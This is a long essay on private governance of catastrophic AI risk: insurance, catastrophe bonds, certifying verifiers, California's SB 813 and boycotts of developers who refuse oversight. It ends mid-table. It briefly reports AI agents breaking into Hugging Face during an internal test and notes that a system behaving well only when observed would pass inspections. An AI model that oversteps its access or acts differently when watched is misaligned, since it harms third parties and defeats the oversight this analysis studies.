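Insurers may still do some good with the cover they can afford to offer. Trout tries to explain when insurance leaves people safer than they would have been without it. In the example of the $30 million safeguard, the insurer can at best undo the harm that insurance caused, because the developer was already buying the safeguard when it was uninsured. To improve on that, the insurer has to correct a fault in the developer's incentives that existed before the insurance. Trout therefore looks first for such faults and then asks whether insurers would bother to correct them.

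Besides companies that cannot pay and rivals that race for customers, he points to managers who stay only a few years. A chief executive who runs the hypothetical developer for five years has a 99.5 percent chance of leaving before any catastrophe, but still faces an annual premium that rises with the danger. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and the founder most willing to race ahead may be the one who most underestimates the risk. Some companies may count on the government to rescue them or look after their victims.

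Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American public and its regulators turned against every nuclear operator, including the careful ones. One careless developer could likewise damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. Even so, each developer is tempted to free-ride on the others' precautions. An insurer that covers them all has no reason to favour one, and can hold them all to the same minimum standard.

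Whether insurers bother to do this depends on the customers, the risk and the market. The conditions Trout identifies suit AI catastrophes only in part:

| Condition | Why it helps | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | One inspection protects a great deal of cover | Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems |
| Large losses that the insurer must pay | It cannot wait for claims and learn from them | Most insurers would rather exclude such losses |
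| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm pays better than hiring lawyers | The law is unsettled and tracing is difficult |
| Stable technology | Lessons from old accidents still apply | Systems change within months |
| A specialised insurer, or one its customers own | It knows the industry and shares its interest in safety | Developers would first have to create one |

Most of the evidence that large losses make insurers work harder to prevent them comes from pollution insurance. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced accidents. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more of an insurer's attention. But insurers can pay for a leaking tank, and we can learn little from these studies about how they would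 treat a loss a hundred times larger than their cover.

Trout concludes that one specialised insurer should cover the leading developers for catastrophes, ideally a *mutual*, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual gain directly when it prevents losses, and they understand one another's technology. He does not expect developers to form one unless a government pushes them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer that could gain from such a policy, though he did the research before he joined and the company did not pay for it.

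A mutual insurer would add expertise but no outside money. It would have a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers only to the extent that its members might have to pay compensation for it. As with shared residual liability, five developers like the hypothetical one would still have too little to lose for the precaution to be worth its cost to them.

### Four catastrophes that insurers have faced

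Insurers have no catastrophic AI claims to learn from, so Trout examines how they handled other rare disasters. He concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they know about, even when they can't measure the risks precisely, and very badly with dangers they hadn't thought of.

Insurers' clearest failure was their handling of terrorism risk before 2001. They commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, and they then restricted the cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because lenders often insist on such cover.

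How well insurers handled COVID-19 depended on the type of policy they sold. Life insurers had long planned for epidemics and came through fairly well. Insurers that sold business interruption insurance had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some lost that argument in court.

Trout's best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums on American reactors that insurers were allowing for one serious accident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation. The most recent government-commissioned report at the time had put the rate at one in 20,000 years. Later accident records showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. Some of this may have been caution rather than foresight, because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand, which can make their estimate of the danger look higher than it is. Even so, the insurers'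 slightly cautious estimate was much more useful than one that was too low by a factor of fifty.

The operator of Three Mile Island had liability cover from a specialised pool of insurers, but the insurers' estimate did not prevent the accident there. Nuclear plant operators then set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer open only to the institute's members. The institute's inspections now affect each operator's premiums. Safety improved greatly, and the arrangement is probably the most promising model for AI developers. But it was also backed by a federal regulator. When one plant owner would not improve, the institute gave damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the owner's chief executive lost his job. The operators also created the institute and the mutual only after an accident, and a similar response by AI developers would come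 too late if the first AI accident were catastrophic.

Cyber insurance makes money even in bad years. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out about 32 cents per dollar of premium that year. Their losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, when criminals took advantage of people working from home. Trout counts this as a failure to foresee the pandemic, which seems generous to the insurers, since their policies covered attacks on computers. He acknowledges that insurers' profits also depend on excluding the worst attacks or strictly limiting what they pay for them.

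Experts have been warning about AI catastrophes for years, so by Trout's account insurers should be able to price them. But insurers may simply refuse to cover a known danger. Before 2000, when people feared that old software would fail on 1 January, insurers usefully pressed their customers to repair their computers, but they also rewrote their policies so as not to pay if the repairs failed.

### What cyber insurers failed to do

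Insurers can be profitable without regulating their customers well. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University argue that this happened in cyber insurance, and they expect AI insurance to repeat it. According to CSIS, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and coverage instead of on making customers more secure. Insurers asked for few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They never systematically pooled their records of attacks, so they had little evidence about which measures worked.

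Cyber insurers may have made ransomware more profitable. They routinely reimbursed customers who paid criminals to unlock their computers, which arguably financed further attacks. An individual insurer had good reason to pay if the ransom was cheaper than rebuilding the customer's systems, even though the payment put everyone else at greater risk.

Insurers also helped some customers avoid blame. After an attack, an insurer may send in lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of its mistakes could help someone sue. The customer then can't learn from the attack. This failure would be especially serious for harms that are hard to trace. Suppose an insurer covers the invented developer for $20 billion, and victims can prove their case half the time. The insurer's expected claims are $10 million a year. The $500 million precaution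 would halve that figure. Keeping records so poor that victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time would also halve it, and would cost almost nothing.

Trout agrees that this happens and thinks only public policy can fix it. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have left them less to hide, so cyber insurers have put more effort into preventing attacks. The strict liability he favours for certain catastrophes would also remove lawyers' reason to conceal carelessness, though they could still dispute whose system caused the damage. Protection firms could write similar duties into contracts, but a developer and its insurer would both have reason to refuse.

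He is more optimistic about inspection. Cyber insurers used to send customers a long questionnaire once a year, but many now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as a second proof of identity at login. AI systems should be easier to test than nuclear reactors, because an insurer can cheaply attack a copy of a model to see how it fails. These methods are improvements, but they find only faults that a test can reveal, so a system that behaves well whenever it might be observed would pass.

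Trout's other reply is that crude prices still help. If an insurer cannot judge how careful a developer is, it can charge according to the developer's size and how widely businesses use its products. Developers would then pay more as they expanded, which should restrain a reckless race. But the invented developer would pay the same $2 billion with or without the precaution, and could save money only by scaling back its business.

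### Insurers' retreat from AI

The market in 2026 is closer to the sceptics' picture. CSIS cites an April report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers sought such exclusions during the year. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse to pay if anyone alleged that AI had played a part. Some insurers want the exclusion only as an option. AIG has obtained permission for one and says it has no current plans to use it.

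Most existing policies don't mention AI and probably cover it by default. A July report by AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that weren't priced for it. An insurer that covers AI by accident doesn't know to inspect anything. Once it excludes AI, it knows about the danger but no longer has money at stake.

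A few specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re agrees with a customer how accurate an AI system should be and pays if the system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. They mostly serve businesses that sell or use AI products, and these businesses must let the insurer examine how they manage their systems. This scrutiny is a worthwhile way to regulate ordinary failures, but the cover is too small for a catastrophe, since $50 million split among the 200 million people in the invented catastrophe would be 25 cents each.

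The leading developers need much more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. If OpenAI's insurers faced the invented risk, the precaution would save them $150,000 a year. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a developer's catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance company that a business sets up and owns to insure itself. Because the developer controls its captive, the captive can't provide an independent check.

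Insurers' standard test of whether they can cover a risk uses nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, applied it to generative AI in October 2025. By CSIS's account, AI failed three criteria outright and strained most of the others. It failed on the largest possible loss because thousands of businesses use the same few models, so one defect could hurt them all at once, and an insurer with 10,000 customers could face claims from all of them together. It also failed because insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Demand is not the main obstacle, since more than 90 percent of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed for the Geneva Association's study saw a need for AI cover.

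CSIS worries that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, and using less AI would reduce some risks. But it would do little to reduce the risks from developers themselves. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face, and it did not need insurance to run the test.

### What rival insurers do to the conditions

Competition could draw some insurers back into the market, because a new risk is also a new source of business. Trout explains that insurers often enter a new market by selling a little cheap cover and learning from the claims. The insurer that sells the most cover gathers the most data, which encourages all of them to charge too little. This approach is tolerable for chatbots that give bad advice but useless for a catastrophe, because insurers would have no claims to learn from until the enormous losses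 had already happened.

Competition also works against strict conditions. Suppose an insurer offers the invented developer $20 billion of cover on condition that it takes the $500 million precaution, which would save the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims. A rival could drop the condition, charge $20 million more, and make a larger profit while saving the developer $480 million. The first insurer would then have to drop the condition too. Even an insurer without rivals would make more by selling the developer an exemption. Strict conditions survive competition only when they save the insurer more than they cost the customer. For a precaution this expensive, the insurer would need roughly $1 trillion at stake.

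Competing insurers also spend less on safety research, because a rival that paid for none of it can charge less, like Murphy's Moocher Insurance. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

Kidnap insurance is an exception to the usual need for a state. Kidnappers may prefer insured victims because they expect a bigger ransom, much as ransomware gangs may prefer insured companies. Kidnap insurers have made serious efforts to prevent this, and scholars think they can do so because only a few of them share the market. Private insurers can evidently restrain one another when there are few enough of them to notice if one stops cooperating.

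Insurers seem to monitor best when there are few of them or only one, which is a problem for David Friedman's version of private protection because it relies on thousands of firms. A single insurer that every AI developer needed could decide which companies were allowed to build advanced AI. If it abused that power or was wrong about what was dangerous, developers would have no other insurer to turn to.

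### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers don't have enough money, investors might supply more. Insurers already pass part of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through *catastrophe bonds*, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly sum, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, the money would help pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond matured.

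This avoids the problem of an insurer that cannot pay, because the money is there before anything goes wrong. The contract still has to define the disaster, or *trigger*, and the proposal considers three ways to do so:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate but slow, and it requires victims to trace the harm.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This is quick, but the event may not match the harm.
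- Total losses from AI across the industry pass a set level. Nobody has to decide which developer was responsible.

The third trigger is the most useful for harms that are hard to trace, although someone must still establish that AI caused them. But under this trigger, a careful developer's investors lose their money when a careless rival causes the disaster. The proposal would therefore tie each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices, so that careful developers would pay less every year, whoever caused the losses. The index would require outside audits, because bond investors have no inspectors of their own.

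Investors would want a high return for a danger that nobody can measure well. AI Frontiers assumes that they expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top, which makes the coupon 10% to 14% of the money they put up. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

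At the starting size, a developer that halved its risk would save about $5 million a year if the index reflected the change and the coupon fell in proportion. That could pay for better testing but not for the $500 million precaution. One advantage of investors' high price is that a developer saves several times the expected loss it prevents. At the same multiples, a bond of roughly $140 billion to $200 billion would make the precaution worthwhile for the hypothetical developer, whereas an insurer charging only for expected claims would have to cover $1 trillion. The bond's coupon would be about $1 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion would be unlikely to choose to pay that, because in the catastrophe nearly all the money would go to victims it could not otherwise have compensated.

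Investors also have to consider what else they would lose in an AI disaster. Catastrophe bonds appeal to large funds because events such as hurricanes do little to the stock market as a whole. An AI disaster would probably send AI companies' shares down on the same day the bond paid out. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. It adds that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a warning that the danger is greater than developers or regulators have assumed. It might be, but investors also avoid bonds whose terms they don't understand, and a developer could reasonably blame the lack of buyers on that.

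## Private firms that certify AI developers

A *verification organization*, or verifier, assesses AI developers or their systems against a safety standard and certifies the ones that pass. It sells this service to those who need someone to inspect a developer for them, such as investors in a catastrophe bond, a hospital that buys AI agents, or a protection firm with a million clients. Verification happens before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on identifying who caused the harm. If a verifier gets the hypothetical developer to take its $500 million precaution, the public gains $1 billion a year, even if a catastrophe would have been impossible to trace. But an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay claims, whereas a verifier keeps its fee, so verifiers need some other incentive to be honest.

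### Compulsory and voluntary schemes

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that industry bodies should not settle political questions such as how much risk is worth taking. It proposes that the government set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on the required level of safety, because one that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

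The main attraction is that the market would draw money and engineers into inspection. In a hypothetical example from an earlier version of the proposal, OpenAI's safety team leaves to sell its tools to the whole industry. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

One verifier could also hold licences from several countries, each with its own targets, so a developer would not need a new inspector in every market. In a similar arrangement for medical devices, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private auditor. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018.

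In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes voluntary certification. A government commission would license private verifiers, which would audit each participating developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. Ball points out that people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks juries are too unpredictable to set standards for AI. He also notes that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

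A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection. The protection also wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI would still have been liable for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test. Ball would let legislators limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million.

| | Compulsory market (Hadfield and Clark) | Voluntary scheme (Ball) |
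|---|---|---|
| Who pays the verifier? | The developer | Presumably the developer, since verifiers compete on cost |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, from those with a licence |
| What does certification earn? | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by users |
| Who can take it away? | The verifier can penalise the developer, and the government can revoke the verifier's licence | The verifier can end a developer's protection, and the government can revoke the verifier's licence, which ends the protection of all its clients |

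The value of Ball's legal protection depends on what a developer expects to pay in court, so developers gain least from joining when harms are hardest to trace. The hypothetical developer expects to lose $100 million a year to claims over the catastrophe if victims can always trace it, and $25 million if they can trace it a quarter of the time. The developer would not spend $500 million on a precaution to avoid either loss.

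Protection from ordinary lawsuits could make up the difference. Suppose the developer also expects to pay $800 million a year for frauds and break-ins that its users commit and victims can trace. If certification shielded it from those claims, a verifier could require the precaution and the developer would still save at least $300 million a year before the verifier's fee. This is a clever way to pay for protection against an untraceable catastrophe, but the victims of fraud and break-ins would lose their right to sue the developer. The arrangement would also last only until another verifier offered the same legal protection without the precaution.

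### The developer that stays out

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's preference for markets but doubts that Ball's incentive would work when it matters most. A developer that believes its next system will transform the world may not care much about lawsuits, because it expects the world in which it could be sued to change too. Leicht asks why such a developer wouldn't opt out. He accepts that these cases are rare, but thinks they include many of the ways AI could go badly wrong.

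Leicht would therefore keep a government body able to step in before a release. That body would need much of the same expertise as the private verifiers, because it could recognise an unusually dangerous system only by studying ordinary ones. He worries that legislators would stop paying for this expertise once private firms were handling the everyday work.

Developers can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny, since they can more easily argue that security-sensitive information is unsafe with a private company than with the government. The government could require verifiers to meet strict security standards, but the expense would keep new verifiers out of the market.

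Leicht also objects that Ball's scheme needs developers to keep fearing liability law, which gives legislators a reason not to improve it. According to Leicht, Ball responds that he "rejects the casino" of unpredictable verdicts. Leicht replies that the scheme leaves verdicts unpredictable so that developers will want to avoid them.

Ball's paper partly answers the concern that developers can opt out of the scheme. A developer that stays out remains subject to ordinary liability, and Ball wants only "a modicum of order" and thinks complete control is impossible. This is a fair defence of the scheme as an improvement on existing law, but ordinary liability does almost nothing to restrain a developer that stays out when nobody can trace a catastrophe to its source.

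Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by making certification compulsory. Their scheme therefore depends on a government willing to regulate, and they concede that the scheme can't create the political will.

### When the assessed company pays

Both designs let developers choose their verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. If two verifiers split five leading developers between them, one has at most two clients, and refusing to certify either could cost it half its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that an industry with very few developers might not support real competition between verifiers. They also suggest that a government could oversee five or ten verifiers more easily than 1,000 companies, but this advantage disappears when there are only five companies.

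Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, cite America's credit-rating agencies as a warning. These private companies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the grades. In the 1930s, governments began to forbid banks from buying bonds with poor grades, and in the 1970s the agencies started charging the borrowers instead. A borrower then needed a good grade to sell its bonds to many institutions, and it was paying the company that graded it.

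Credit rating agencies rated Enron highly up to its bankruptcy in 2001. In the 2008 financial crisis, they abruptly downgraded whole classes of mortgage investments from the top grade to junk.

Credit rating agencies faced very few restraints. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had approved some agencies in 1973 without setting up direct supervision, and it shielded them from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. A 2006 law gave the commission more power but forbade it to regulate how agencies arrived at their ratings. Two agencies dominated the market, and so many financial rules referred to their ratings that a threat to withdraw their approval was hard to believe.

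A market anarchist could reply that government caused this failure by making the grades compulsory. This is partly right, because investors who lose money when a grade is wrong want accurate grades, and an agency that depends on their fees has good reason to provide them. But a false certificate for the invented developer would hurt 200 million strangers with $10 a year each at stake, and most of them would leave others to pay for the inspection. They also couldn't decline the risk from an AI system the way an investor can refuse to buy a bond with a bad grade.

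Ball tries to prevent lenient certification by punishing all of a verifier's clients together. In his example, two developers choose the most lenient verifier, and one of them causes a major harm. The government revokes the verifier's licence, so the other developer also loses its protection from lawsuits. This risk gives each developer a reason to prefer a stricter verifier. However, the government can apply this rule only if someone traces the harm to a certified developer. It might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that served most of the industry, as it hesitated to act against the credit-rating agencies.

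A company that inspects itself has an even stronger reason to be lenient. America's aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification of Boeing aircraft, and two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. A 2015 government report found that one official oversaw nearly 400 manufacturing staff who were doing the regulator's work, but reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield would replace such staff with independent verifiers, but stress that the government must still pay for enough officials to check the verifiers.

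### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India suggests that private inspectors can become much more honest if someone changes how they get their work and their pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. According to 3ie, an organisation that reported on the evaluation, the sample contained 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers moved 233 of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. J-PAL, a research network, describes most of the differences:

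| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant negotiated a price and paid the auditor | A fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Independent teams repeated 20 percent of readings |
| Bonus | None | Extra pay for accuracy in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, though actual emissions were usually higher. About 29 percent of their reports contained falsified readings, according to GlobalDev. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, according to 3ie, and the plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's pollution regulator introduced random assignment of auditors in 2015.

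The plants got all these changes together, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each change contributed. But the experiment is very encouraging for private inspection, because the state did not have to replace the auditors with officials.

It is less encouraging for the two AI designs, because it took away the plant's freedom to choose its auditor, whereas both designs let the developer choose. A government could combine the approaches by licensing several AI verifiers, assigning them at random and paying them from a pool funded by every developer. Verifiers could still compete for licences and accuracy bonuses. Protection firms could set up the same arrangement by contract if the developers agreed.

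Measuring AI risk is also much harder than measuring pollution. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that the auditors and the people checking them used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a false report. No instrument measures the chance of an AI catastrophe, so two honest verifiers could reach very different conclusions about the same developer, and a dishonest one could defend a false report as a reasonable judgment.

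Checking an AI verifier's work could be expensive too. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by California state senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Relying on OpenAI in this way doesn't make the findings wrong, but the teams checking Gujarat's auditors did not have to rely on the factories for their equipment.

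### Paying verifiers who find nothing

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why verifiers may not stay alert even if a government pays them for every unsafe developer they catch. In the model, a verifier decides whether to invest in good detection, and developers see its choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Good detection costs the verifier 1 unit more than poor detection. In one of the main cases, a verifier with good detection catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time, and one with poor detection never does.

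The difficulty arises when developers are careful only if they face a good verifier. A good verifier then deters them all, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover the 1 unit it spent. It ends up worse off than a poor verifier, which also earns no bounty but has spent nothing. So verifiers learn to stop investing, and developers learn that they can be careless.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every verifier unless the government discovers unsafe conduct that it should have detected. They call this a *vigilant incentive*. With a payment of 1.2 units, the verifier's results are:

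| Payment rule | Good detection | Poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching unsafe developers | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless it misses unsafe conduct | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

Vigilant incentives make it profitable for verifiers to invest in good detection. When the researchers simulated verifiers and developers who copied their more successful peers, the bounties left almost all the verifiers with poor detection, while the vigilant incentives led many to invest. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat was similar, since auditors earned it for correct readings rather than for catching polluters. In the model, however, if the payments are too generous or detection is too good, verifiers may slow down projects that society would have been better off allowing.

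This result depends on the government discovering what verifiers miss. If it discovers only a quarter of these failures, a poor verifier keeps its 1.2 units three times out of four, for an average of 0.9, and again does better than a good one. The payment would have to exceed 4 units to make good detection worthwhile. The same arithmetic applies to the damages multiplier, but a multiplier fails when the developer cannot pay, while the government can always withhold a payment it has not yet made.

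The government may learn almost nothing about how careful a verifier is from its record of preventing catastrophes. Suppose a careless verifier oversees five developers for ten years, and each developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that none occurs is about 95 percent. If a careful verifier had persuaded all five to halve the risk, the chance would be about 98 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the government had licensed a careful verifier.

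A government can use accident rates to judge a verifier of self-driving cars, but it has to judge a verifier of catastrophic risks by its methods. In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, verifiers would try to get a model to help produce dangerous toxins, and a government expert group would decide whether their tests justified "high confidence" that the model could not be misused in this way. This is sensible, but officials would have to understand the tests almost as well as the verifiers do, and governments' lack of technical knowledge was one of the main reasons for using private verifiers.

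### California's law

California has adopted a voluntary scheme, apparently without the legal protection that was supposed to attract developers. McNerney introduced the bill, SB 813, in February 2025. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version could have protected developers from liability in civil actions over models that a private body had certified. At that time, the bill called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to Plural's *SB 813*.

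The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. By January 2026 the bill called the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Assembly passed a later version 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

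*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework under California's Government Operations Agency. Verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The summary does not mention protection from lawsuits.

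Dropping that protection would leave victims' rights intact but remove the main incentive Ball's proposal gives developers to take part. They might still want a certificate to reassure customers. Ball expects reputation to matter a great deal to developers that sell to large companies, perhaps more than a government fine would. But those customers mostly want to know that a product will work safely for them, so a certificate could satisfy them without covering catastrophic risks to everyone else.

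Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the bill creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry helps a hospital avoid an auditor that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it does not require developers to hire one. Compulsory audits, like those in Illinois's SB 315, would also cover developers that don't volunteer. They would still need a rule about who chooses and pays the auditor, or they could create the same captive market that credit-rating agencies had.

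SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify verifiers. The agency will have to decide what counts as independence in a field where much of the expertise comes from the developers. Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff may come from the industry.

### Certificates that customers demand

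Large customers can sometimes impose inspections on suppliers without a government. Clark and Hadfield give the example of clothing retailers after a factory fire in Bangladesh in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in 2013. American retailers wrote safety standards into supplier contracts and set up a body to inspect the factories. European retailers went further and agreed that arbitrators could enforce their safety commitments, including promises to pay for safety programmes.

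The retailers' factory inspections are a good precedent for private protection, because they were meant to protect factory workers, who were not the retailers' customers. A supplier that refused inspection could lose some of the world's biggest buyers. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies could likewise refuse to deal with AI developers without a certificate. But the retailers acted after disasters that were easy to trace to particular buildings. If nobody could connect an AI disaster with a developer, that developer's customers would have much less reason to feel ashamed of buying from it.

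The certificate would also have to cover what the developer does internally, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Many customers would be content with tests of the product they buy, but Ball would have verifiers assess the whole company, including models it never releases. That is the right scope for catastrophic risk, and insurers' inspections need it too.

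These inspections protect the public only from developers that submit to them. Suppose four developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a fifth, more reckless developer has a 6-in-1,000 chance. Together they pose a risk of about 10 in 1,000. If the four careful developers accept certification and halve their risk, the total falls by only a fifth, to about 8 in 1,000.

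## Enforcement against developers who refuse

Suppose the reckless fifth developer, which has a 6-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, refuses certification, buys no insurance, names no arbitrator, and expects that nobody could ever trace a catastrophe to it. The $500 million precaution would halve its risk. That would be worth $6 billion a year to the public, or $30 for each of the 200 million people at risk, but it would save the developer nothing. Someone has to make refusal cost the developer more than $500 million a year.

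### Refusing to trade

Soares's preferred penalty is a general refusal to trade with anyone who steals or can't cover his liabilities. A developer needs customers, chips, electricity and staff, so such a boycott would be crushing.

People would first have to know whom to avoid. Medieval traders had the same problem, and Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) describes a well-known model of how they might have solved it. In the model, each merchant knows who has cheated him but not who has cheated others. A private judge, called the Law Merchant, keeps a record of past trades and settles disputes so that traders can deal safely with strangers. A public list of developers that had refused arbitration would serve the same purpose and cost very little.

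A merchant who checks a trader's record protects himself, because a man who cheated one trader may cheat the next. Boycotting a developer that refuses doesn't protect the customer in this way, since the developer may pay its bills on time and sell an excellent product. Suppose it has 100 million customers and makes a profit of $40 a year on each. To cost it $500 million, a boycott would have to take away 12.5 million customers. If each boycotter loses $50 a year by using a worse service, together they give up $625 million and the public gains $6 billion. But each boycotter pays $50 for a $30 benefit that he would get anyway if enough other people joined.

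Threatening a boycott can hurt customers less than holding one, because they can keep buying if the developer gives in. But the developer has little reason to believe the threat, since customers would lose by carrying it out.

### Chips, computing, money and insurance

Suppliers are easier to organise than customers because there are fewer of them. Suppose the refusing developer spends $10 billion a year on cloud computing, $3 billion of which is profit for the seller, and five companies could supply it. If four refuse to sell, the fifth gets the whole $3 billion and can probably raise its price.

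Medieval merchants had trouble sustaining boycotts of cities whose princes had seized a trader's goods. Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, explain that as trade fell, each merchant who still came was worth more to the city. The prince could then credibly promise to treat these merchants well, and their trade might be enough to defeat the boycott. The merchants' guilds enforced boycotts by threatening to expel anyone who broke them, which worked because membership was valuable. Cloud companies would probably need something like a guild to sustain a boycott of a developer.

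At some points in the supply chain there are hardly any suppliers to organise. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Suppose a single company controlled the refuser's supply and earned the same $3 billion a year from it. Nobody could undercut this supplier, but carrying out a threat to stop selling would lose it $3 billion a year. Even if it would bear a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, the precaution would save it only $600 million a year. A bluff might work, because the developer would rather spend $500 million than lose its computing. However, a supplier that can make a developer spend $500 million on safety can instead charge it $500 million more for chips, which the supplier's shareholders would prefer.

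Investors are much harder to organise. If a developer that refuses needs $10 billion, investors' reluctance would have to raise its cost of capital by five percentage points to cost it $500 million a year. Anyone who still invests would earn those extra five points, which gives investors a reason to fund it anyway. A profitable developer may not need new money at all.

Withdrawing insurance has no effect on a developer that has already declined it. The sanction works only when someone else requires cover, as ports did with tankers carrying Iranian oil.

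### Force by protection firms

David Friedman's argument that honest protection firms can outspend a firm that serves thieves might seem to apply here, since the precaution is worth twelve times what it costs. If just one person in ten paid the full $30, the firms would have $600 million a year to spend.

But the developer would fight much harder if its survival were at stake. A company worth $100 billion might spend billions to avoid being shut down. Friedman also says that a firm that settles its disputes on the battlefield has already lost, because clients don't want battles in their front yards. That applies at least as much to a firm that attacks a developer as to one that defends it. The attacking firm's clients can move to a cheaper firm that stays out of the fight, and they will be just as safe if the attack succeeds.

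Friedman's firms must also pay for their mistakes, just as a citizen who shot at a prowler and hit the postman would. Suppose a group of firms destroys the data centres of a developer who refuses, when the chance of no catastrophe that year was already 994 in 1,000. An arbitrator who wanted proof of danger might well conclude that the firms had wrecked a harmless company, and order them to pay damages.

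| Sanction | Who bears the cost | Who gains by breaking ranks | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
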